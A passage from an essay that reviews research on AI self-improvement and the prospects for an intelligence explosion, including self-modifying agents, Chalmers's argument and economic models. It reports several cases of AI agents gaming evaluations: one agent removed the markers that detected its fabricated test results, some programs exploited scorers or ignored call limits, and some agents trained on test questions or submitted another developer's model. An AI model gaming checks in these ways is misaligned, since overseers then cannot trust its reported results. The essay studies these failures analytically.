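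The score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% after 80 cycles, which took about two weeks. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents acquired better editing tools, and some made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores for those versions come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14%.

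| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working version modifies itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, and so never benefited from earlier improvements, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. Some of the gain was therefore recursive, but well over half came from having an unchanging agent try many edits and using a benchmark to select among them.

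The setup without an archive is the closest to the old picture of one mind rewriting itself, and it achieved almost nothing. A bad edit handicapped every later version. In the full system, the best agent's line of descent went through two dips in performance, which the system could tolerate because other branches remained available.

This is further reason to see the archive as a population of successors rather than a single mind. The system still falls short of a successor chain because every agent in the archive uses the same model and nobody trains a new one.

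### Models that write their own training data

SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes a model's weights. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given short passages of text and wrote down what followed from each one. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on these notes, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The notes that led to the best answers became training examples, which taught the model to write more useful notes. The model wrote its own training data, but the questions came from an existing dataset with known answers.

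The unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passages alone raised this to only 33.5%, and training it on its own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored when trained on notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds brought smaller gains. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style of note-taking that broke a passage into simple facts, which left little more to learn.

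The same researchers also let a model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. The success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before the model had learned to choose and 100% with settings chosen by humans. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, which they had picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL has two limits that matter for take-off. When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. Each update also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because it required a small training run. At that rate, evaluating a round of 250 updates one at a time would take two to three hours, even for a small model learning from paragraphs. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), also lets the model propose the templates for its notes, with 750 updates to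 evaluate per round.

### The strongest self-modifying agents of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should work on next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

This brought no advantage on coding, where the full Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's score. It did help in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, where the score rose from zero to 71% while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero. However, the starting agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that.

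The most interesting experiment directly measured how well meta agents could improve other agents. The researchers froze meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, then gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent for grading olympiad mathematics. The original meta agent typically achieved no gain. The developed ones achieved a gain of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost all of it remained when the researchers transferred only the meta agent. Among other things, the developed meta agents had added a record of past scores and a set of notes. One note was about an earlier change that had over-corrected, leaving the agent accepting 94% of papers.

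This passes the test that Liu and colleagues proposed, since the improver itself got better and the improvement carried over to a new field. But the advantage did not last. After 200 rounds of self-modification, the hyperagents with a head start reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups used the same frozen model and faced the same tests, so a better improver may just reach the same ceiling sooner.

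Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say themselves that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The loop also needs a strong model to work. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a study of how attackers could corrupt self-modifying agents, tried to run Hyperagents on three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models produced only empty or broken edits, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

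Other work has focused on the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent can have excellent ones. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes the benchmark from the loop. Its system, ELITE, proposes several improvements to one parent and builds each separately. It then reads the resulting code, works out which changes are compatible, and combines those in a single descendant. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs.

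ELITE raised its agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. On the same tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3%, fewer than two tasks ahead of ELITE. ELITE finished 8.8 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times faster than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

This is the best evidence so far for something like Yudkowsky's picture, in which an AI improves itself by understanding its own code. It works because a scaffold is ordinary code, and models can read code but not weights. Even so, understanding the code made the search more efficient but did not improve the final agent.

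### Karpathy's automated experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives a single agent a small language model to experiment on. According to VibeCodeHQ, the agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if it lowers validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held back from training.

Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) reports that an AI agent made 110 changes in one 12-hour run and reduced the loss from 0.862415 to 0.858039, or about half a percent. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that in a two-day run, the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together these cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though Karpathy had already optimized the code heavily.

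The individual gains are less certain. VibeCodeHQ reports that all 20 also worked on a model with twice as many layers. But adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, notes that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile." Testing hundreds of changes against the same data also risks false discoveries. If a useless change had a 1% chance of looking like an improvement, 700 experiments would produce about seven of them.

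Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. But an AI agent can read research papers and form hypotheses, whereas AutoML tends to rely on random variation or evolutionary search (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy's approach also works outside AI. Willison reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant on Liquid, the company's template software, and made it 53% faster after about 120 experiments.

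In Autoresearch, an agent improves a different and much smaller model, so it is not self-modification, though people often cite it as an example. The smaller model never takes over the research, and the 700th experiment comes from the same underlying agent as the first. Autoresearch is better seen as a small piece of a successor chain, without the step that hands the work to the successor.

### Why the gains level off

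Most of these systems could change a good deal about themselves, but not the part that did most of the thinking.

| System | What it could change | What judged the change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its improver program | Scores on algorithm tasks | The model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Coding benchmarks | The model and the search procedure |
| SEAL | Its weights | Questions with known answers | The learning procedure |
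| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including how it modifies itself | Benchmarks in several fields | The model and the tests |
| ELITE | Its scaffold | The model's reading of the code, plus checks that it runs | The model |
| Autoresearch | Another model's training code | Validation loss | The agent |

A better scaffold mostly helps a model make fuller use of abilities it already has. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. If the scaffold lets it make five independent attempts and reliably picks out a correct one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This simple change brings a large gain, but such gains can't be repeated many times, and extra attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine. They would like it to rewrite its own training script, but left this for later because training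 a model is expensive.

**Gains can also stay within the test that produced them, though the evidence is mixed.** The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench did even better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with the starting agent's 19.0%. It also doubled the starting score on Polyglot. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Coding is also an unusually favorable case, because an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing itself, unlike one that gets better at writing poetry.

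**Systems often find ways to score well without doing the task.** In one experiment with the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program returned its answers in an unexpected shape and the scoring code gave it an "accuracy" of over 1000%. In another, the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the model, and the improver selected programs that ignored the limits because they did better.

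The clearest case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its model sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. They detected the fabricated results using markers that recorded real tool use. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the results it still fabricated went undetected. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible.

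The longer a loop runs, the more chances it has to find such a flaw, and an agent that exploits one looks successful and becomes a parent of later agents. The flaw can also be accidental. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reports having to deal with an answer-key leak in the Hyperagents setup.

**A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can get worse.** Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose a model produces some rare fact or style in one of every thousand documents on average, and its successor learns only from a thousand documents that it wrote. The chance that the rare item is missing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, neither the successor nor later generations that train only on one another's output can learn it. Mistakes also pass uncorrected from one generation to the next.

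A model can still benefit from training on data it generated. SEAL's model improved even when it trained on its own unfiltered notes, because each note was about a real passage that supplied outside information. Filtering the notes against known answers improved it further. The danger comes from repeating the process without fresh data or a reliable check.

### Would stronger systems do better?

People who expect more from self-modification can reply that small gains by weak systems are little evidence of how much strong systems would gain. I find this persuasive up to a point.

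The Self-Taught Optimizer made GPT-3.5 worse and GPT-4 better with the same procedure. Hyperagents made real progress with Claude but none with three open models. If self-modification fails below some level of capability, experiments on weaker models would have shown little even if it works well in stronger ones. None of the main experiments has let a leading model change its own weights at scale.

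But companies trained the stronger models in these comparisons as new models, not through self-modification, and the self-modifying agents then benefited from them. So far, the reply therefore depends on something like a successor chain to supply the stronger systems. Better models may also need less scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues note that recent models have allowed scaffolds for coding benchmarks to become simpler, although they expect complex real-world tasks to still need scaffolds.

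An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take a capable agent that can change its training as well as its scaffold, and let it modify itself for many generations with no newer model from outside. After each generation, they would freeze the current version and give it a fixed amount of compute to improve a fresh copy of the same starting system, on tasks that neither had seen. They would give the original version the same compute for comparison. This extends a test that Hyperagents passed once, with an underlying model that did not change.

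The case for single-system self-improvement would be much stronger if each generation were better at making improvements than the last, and the gains held steady or grew over about ten generations. If the gains shrank to nothing after two or three generations, even with a leading model that had access to its own weights, it would be hard to keep attributing the lack of sustained gains to weak systems.

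## How would human-level AIs design a stronger successor?

So far, self-modifying agents have got stronger underlying models only when companies trained new ones. In a successor chain, AI systems would train the new models themselves. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a careful general argument that such a chain would go far beyond human ability. His argument doesn't assume that any system can modify itself.

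### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: people will create AI before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
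3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with a slow take-off. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. Lacking that ability does not count as a defeater, because counting it would make the argument trivially true.

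The case for equivalence, the premise that AI can reach human level, is that the brain is a machine we should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. A successor chain depends on this premise because it starts with human-level AI.

Human-level AIs would have to take the step called extension. This step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that we can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give us more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's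 leading models all come from machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method looks safer now than it did in 2010, when nobody knew which method would work.

For amplification, Chalmers numbers the generations. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its human or artificial creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is better by at least δ, the differences eventually add up to AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If δ is 1.1, so that each generation is 10% better than the last, the number of generations needed is

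n = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3

which means that the 49th generation gets there.

This works only if an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. For example, a designer that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor could produce a system 10% more intelligent than the best its predecessor could design. The thesis only has to be true of one kind of system, for as many generations as the chain needs.

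The argument also works without the idea of general intelligence, as long as some ability G helps a system create others with more of G, and some ability H that we care about rises with G. Here G would be skill at AI research, and H might be skill at science or warfare.

Chalmers accepts that the chain could fail in several ways. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might diminish from one generation to the next. G might rise without raising any interesting H. Or the systems might be able to create successors but not do so, because of a disaster, a lack of resources or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the structural problems, but that a lack of motivation is most likely to stop the process.

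### One generation, step by step

Chalmers says very little about what the designers would actually do. Suppose a company has a model that is as good at AI research as its staff, and enough compute to run thousands of copies. With present methods, one generation would go roughly like this:

1. Copies of the model read the results of earlier experiments and propose changes, such as a different mix of training data, a new network structure or a cheaper form of reinforcement learning.
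2. They write the code for each change and try it on a small model.
3. Other copies make training data. They write problems, attempt each one many times, and keep the solutions that pass a check.
4. A separate group writes tests for the abilities that the successor should have, and hides them from the copies that prepare the data.
5. The copies combine the changes that worked, since two good changes can interfere with each other, and try the combination on larger models to see which gains survive.
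6. The surviving changes go into one large training run, while copies watch for bugs and unwanted behavior.
7. If the new model beats the old one on the hidden tests, the company runs copies of it in place of the old ones, and they start on the next generation.

This is the ordinary work of an AI company, done by models instead of staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar list for its human researchers and their agents, and warns that a failure at any stage can delay the whole loop.

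*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded four AI agents doing much of this on a small scale. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 5.5 with eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and tried to raise its average score on six kinds of task as high as possible. They could use public data and anything their own models produced, but could not get help from other models.

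Each agent assembled roughly 300,000 to 600,000 training examples within the first hour, then fine-tuned the model on them and moved on to reinforcement learning. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as the test required on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning wasn't fixing this because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The agent switched a quarter of the training attempts to the test's way of choosing words and rebuilt its set of training problems, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Another agent used the same idea and reached 61.7.

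The agents then averaged their models' weights together, which brought the score to 65.5. Finally, they had the combined model answer each training problem four times and trained it on the shortest correct answer to each.

After 104 hours, the best model scored 67.3, compared with 15.9 at the start and 66.5 for the standard version that Qwen's developers had post-trained. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, it scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9. It was well behind the developers' version on logic and mathematics, and made up for this mainly on tasks that involve a series of actions. Qwen's best reasoning model of the same size scored 80.5 on the main tests, far ahead of both.

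The new model was much less capable than the agents that trained it, so it could not have taken over their work. Much of the public data had come from stronger models. But four copies of one model ran most of the cycle for more than four days without research advice from people.

### Why the designers need not understand themselves

These agents never needed to know how their own weights or Qwen's worked. When they averaged several models, they changed billions of numbers without knowing what any of them did. One agent increased the difference between its model's weights and the original weights by 20% to 30%, which made the model better at logic and somewhat worse at recalling knowledge. Zhou and colleagues describe the process as "stochastic black-box hill climbing", in which an agent proposes a change, gets a noisy score and keeps the change if the score goes up. The agents' knowledge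 of machine learning made this far more efficient than blind trial and error, because they used it to choose which few changes were worth testing.

Human researchers build better models without understanding their own brains, and human-level AIs could design a successor in much the same way. Anthropic describes most progress between the rare big ideas as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

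The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people could not design a system more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a very different route from the human one. The history of language models strongly supports this answer.

Hill climbing can get stuck on a small hill, where every small change makes things worse even though there is higher ground elsewhere. Chalmers thought designers could also leap to a promising area they had spotted some distance away. The Athanor agents did little leaping. All four chose the same public dataset as their main source within the first hour, and they tried two alternative approaches but dropped each after one round of experiments. Four copies of a model can do four times the work of one, but they produce much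 less than four times the variety of ideas. A company could probably reduce this problem by using several different models or assigning the copies different research directions.

### What the designers do need

**Compute.** The Athanor experiment cost about $11,800, and GPU time made up 91% of that. The agents worked for about 9% of the time and spent most of the rest waiting for training and tests to finish. If they had thought infinitely fast but run the same experiments, they would have finished only about a tenth sooner. Better judgment about which experiments to run would probably have saved much more time.

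AIs designing a successor would need a trustworthy test of whether it is better than they are. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model on a chosen benchmark. Some agents trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that its developers had already post-trained and submitted that instead. In a successor chain, this kind of cheating could let a model design the next generation even if it was no better than its predecessor.

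Scores can mislead even without cheating. One agent in the same study trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on using software tools, well above the official version's 67%, but the official version also had to be good at many other things. Designers who choose the best of many candidates may also pick one that scored well by luck. When the Athanor agents retested 23 of their top models, 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average afterward. The difference averaged only 0.4 points, but that would matter if the real improvements were about as small.

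A system is also harder to test when it is better than its testers. A human-level designer can still test its successor on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as writing a computer program that has to pass a set of tests. Research judgment is harder to test, because it may take months of further research to learn whether the successor chose its projects well.

Human-level AIs would need to pass their goals on to the successor, because the chain stops if a successor doesn't continue the research. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors.

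### Growing and shrinking gains

Even if every generation succeeds in designing a better one, the chain may not go far. Ten generations that each gain 10% reach 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 times the starting level. Suppose instead that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Then the level is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

which never passes about 1.21, however many generations there are. Every generation beats the last, but the total improvement stays at about 21%. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same point with larger gains that never quite double a system's intelligence.

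Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, raised this objection to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied that the definitions already exclude the case, because each generation must beat the last by at least δ. That keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't show that the designers can always produce a generation that meets the definition. Chalmers acknowledges that critics can still question this, and says the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

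Ord points out that gains can shrink with each generation and still add up without limit, for example if they are proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of the generation. The table compares four patterns that all start at a level of 1 and begin with a 10% gain.

| Gain in each generation | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.33 | 2.59 | 117 | None |
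| 98% of the previous gain | 1.32 | 2.40 | 22 | About 131 |
| 10% divided by n | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 | None |
| Half the previous gain | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

The 1/n pattern has no limit but would need more than 600 generations to double the starting level, while the 98% pattern has a limit but passes 100 times the starting level after 144 generations. In practice, how quickly the gains shrink therefore matters more than whether their total is finite. The proportionality thesis is stricter than Chalmers's conclusion requires, since gains that shrank slowly enough would still lead to AI++. How soon they would do so depends on how long each generation takes.

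### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers defended the thesis only briefly. He thought a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10%. As an example, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important.

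*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes two good objections to this example. First, it comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Returns can be high for a while, but the singularity hypothesis requires them to stay high over many generations. Second, the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Restating the example in terms of design ability doesn't fix it, because Turing's machines couldn't design anything, and it is far from obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person.

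Confusing intelligence with design ability is less of a problem for the kind of successor chain described here. A company could train and test its models directly on AI research, so it would not have to rely on general intelligence to produce research ability. The objection about a single moment is harder to answer, and Chalmers's argument contains no answer to it.

Thorstad also gives more general reasons to doubt long periods of very fast growth. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. This depends on the problems rather than on who is working on them, so replacing human researchers with AI would not change it. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chips and power supplies run into physical limits. Exponential increases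 in computing power have brought only linear improvements in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks. Every additional 400 points in a chess rating multiplies the odds in a player's favor by ten, so a steady rise in rating is already exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers noted the general problem that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will probably fail for a rescaled one. For a successor chain, the useful measure is how much more research progress each generation makes than the last with the same resources.

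Thorstad also argues against an extreme form of the hypothesis, in which AI becomes several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The objections are therefore compatible with a shorter chain of successors that surpasses human researchers and then slows down.

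In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman explains how a feedback loop can be real but too weak to accelerate. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on manufacturing, then spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The improvement saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The savings can fund more research, but not nearly enough to start an explosion. Newman also observes that teachers train other teachers without any runaway growth in the quality of teaching.

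A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested that reasoning about designing AI might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a possible parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers and sets off a "teaching explosion". He noted that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. AI designers wouldn't face that second limit, because they can build a larger network. But the parody shows that an activity can be applied to itself without growing explosively.

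Newman thinks the effort needed for each advance in AI might rise faster than AI systems' ability to supply it. Each generation would then improve on its predecessor by less, and progress would level off. He expects the easy improvements to run out and the compute for experiments to grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers. He also thinks a system past the human level would have little left to learn from human writing. He presents this slowdown as a possibility rather than a prediction, and finds it conceivable that progress would instead speed up greatly within months or years.

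In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that smart people create their own training data. Mathematicians, for example, learn from one another's proofs, and a large population of AI systems could do the same. The worry about data looks weaker now, because reinforcement learning can use problems with checkable answers without people solving them first. In the Athanor experiment, reinforcement learning raised the best score by 12 points. Kokotajlo agreed that compute would hold the research back somewhat, but thought that very fast AI researchers would find ways to get more from each experiment.

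The Athanor results also show gains shrinking in the way Newman describes. The agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. But the agents never improved, and they worked on the same small model throughout. In a successor chain, better designers would start again with a new, larger model, though it is an open question whether that would make up for the harder problems they would face.

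### What the chain avoids and what it shares

The main obstacle for the self-modifying agents was that their fixed model limited how much they could improve. A chain of successors avoids this because each new training run can raise that limit. A disappointing successor also leaves its designers intact, so the company can keep using the old model and try again.

Training a successor is much more expensive than rewriting a scaffold, because every new model requires a large training run and many experiments. Each generation in a chain could also improve itself by rewriting its own scaffold while the next model trains.

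Both paths need a test that the systems cannot cheat. Both also face diminishing returns, which affect a program's rewrites of itself as much as a company's new models. Diminishing returns therefore favor the successor chain only if self-modification runs out of useful changes sooner, as it has in experiments where the underlying model stayed fixed.

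## Would each generation make the next one easier or harder to reach?

Each generation of AI uses up some of the easier improvements, but it also provides better researchers to look for the rest. A chain of successors speeds up only if research ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Most attempts to judge whether this would happen use a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

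### The standard model

In Jones's model, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which AI developers have already done.

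Applied to AI, the model is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the labor makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the amount of labor stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 32% longer than the last.

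Steady progress therefore requires more and more researchers. For the growth rate of efficiency to stay constant, β times that rate has to equal λ times the growth rate of labor. This gives the returns parameter:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research labor)

If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If models become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Ord substitutes this into the first equation and gets

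dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). With compute fixed, this rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than one. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal one when λ equals β, but they are different quantities, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

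The table compares two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% less time | 15% more time |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

If r is 1.5, the doublings shorten so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would intervene. He shows that it would also require the time each loop takes to shrink toward zero. If r is below one, acceleration can't sustain itself, but the change can still be enormous. At an r of 0.75, for example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about ten years, even though progress keeps slowing down.

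Efficiency gains translate exactly into labor if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently developers can train a model. More efficient training produces a better model rather than more copies of the old one, so using those estimates means assuming that a model trained with twice the effective compute does twice the work.

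### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires records of both research effort and what it achieved. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found the best data in computer chess, where ratings show how much the program Stockfish improved. They estimated r at 0.825 for Stockfish, which would mean the loop slows down. For other kinds of software, they could give only wide ranges.

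In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question for AI in a report for Forethought, a research group. According to Tadepalli, they assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues note that Eth and Davidson, like Erdil and his co-authors, found that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without some additional feedback, so any explosion would have to come from AI doing the research.

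In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the method from *Estimating Idea Production* to three areas of AI. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table gives the 90% ranges from both studies. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

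| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | |

Only two of these ranges lie entirely above one, and the data behind the one for language models are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. Counting only papers about language misses work in neighboring fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed a lot to residual connections, a feature of modern language models. Counting more academic work would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. For progress, the other part of the ratio, they had only an average rate rather than a year-by-year record.

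The separate exponents also look wrong. λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The figure should be less than two, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the problem and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

They also tried to measure research inputs directly, using OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of the total, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs gives an r of about 0.95. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that this method probably overestimates returns substantially in computer chess, so the true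 r could be lower.

It could also be much higher, because nobody knows how fast efficiency has been improving. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. With the same growth in inputs, r would be 0.35 for the lowest estimate and 2.0 for the highest.

### More copies or more capable ones

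Jones's model adds up research labor without accounting for how capable the researchers are, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

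Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone eventually achieves little, because people still have to do the other tasks. With Tadepalli's figure for how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, an AI that did half the tasks with unlimited compute could raise research output at most sixfold over what humans produce alone. If it did nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. These limits are fairly high because the human researchers would all move to the remaining tasks.

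Greater capability alone doesn't help for long either. If AI can do more tasks but each unit of compute does no more work, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Past a certain point, people go back to doing tasks that AI could do, and further gains in capability add nothing.

Progress accelerates in this model only if the returns on capability and the returns on efficiency both exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based partly on measurements by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, of the length of tasks AI models can complete. He estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85% in the fifth with the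 fastest.

I would not treat 49% as even a rough probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model includes only the compute needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and training runs, which many skeptics expect to limit progress.

### Can AI labor make up for a shortage of experiments?

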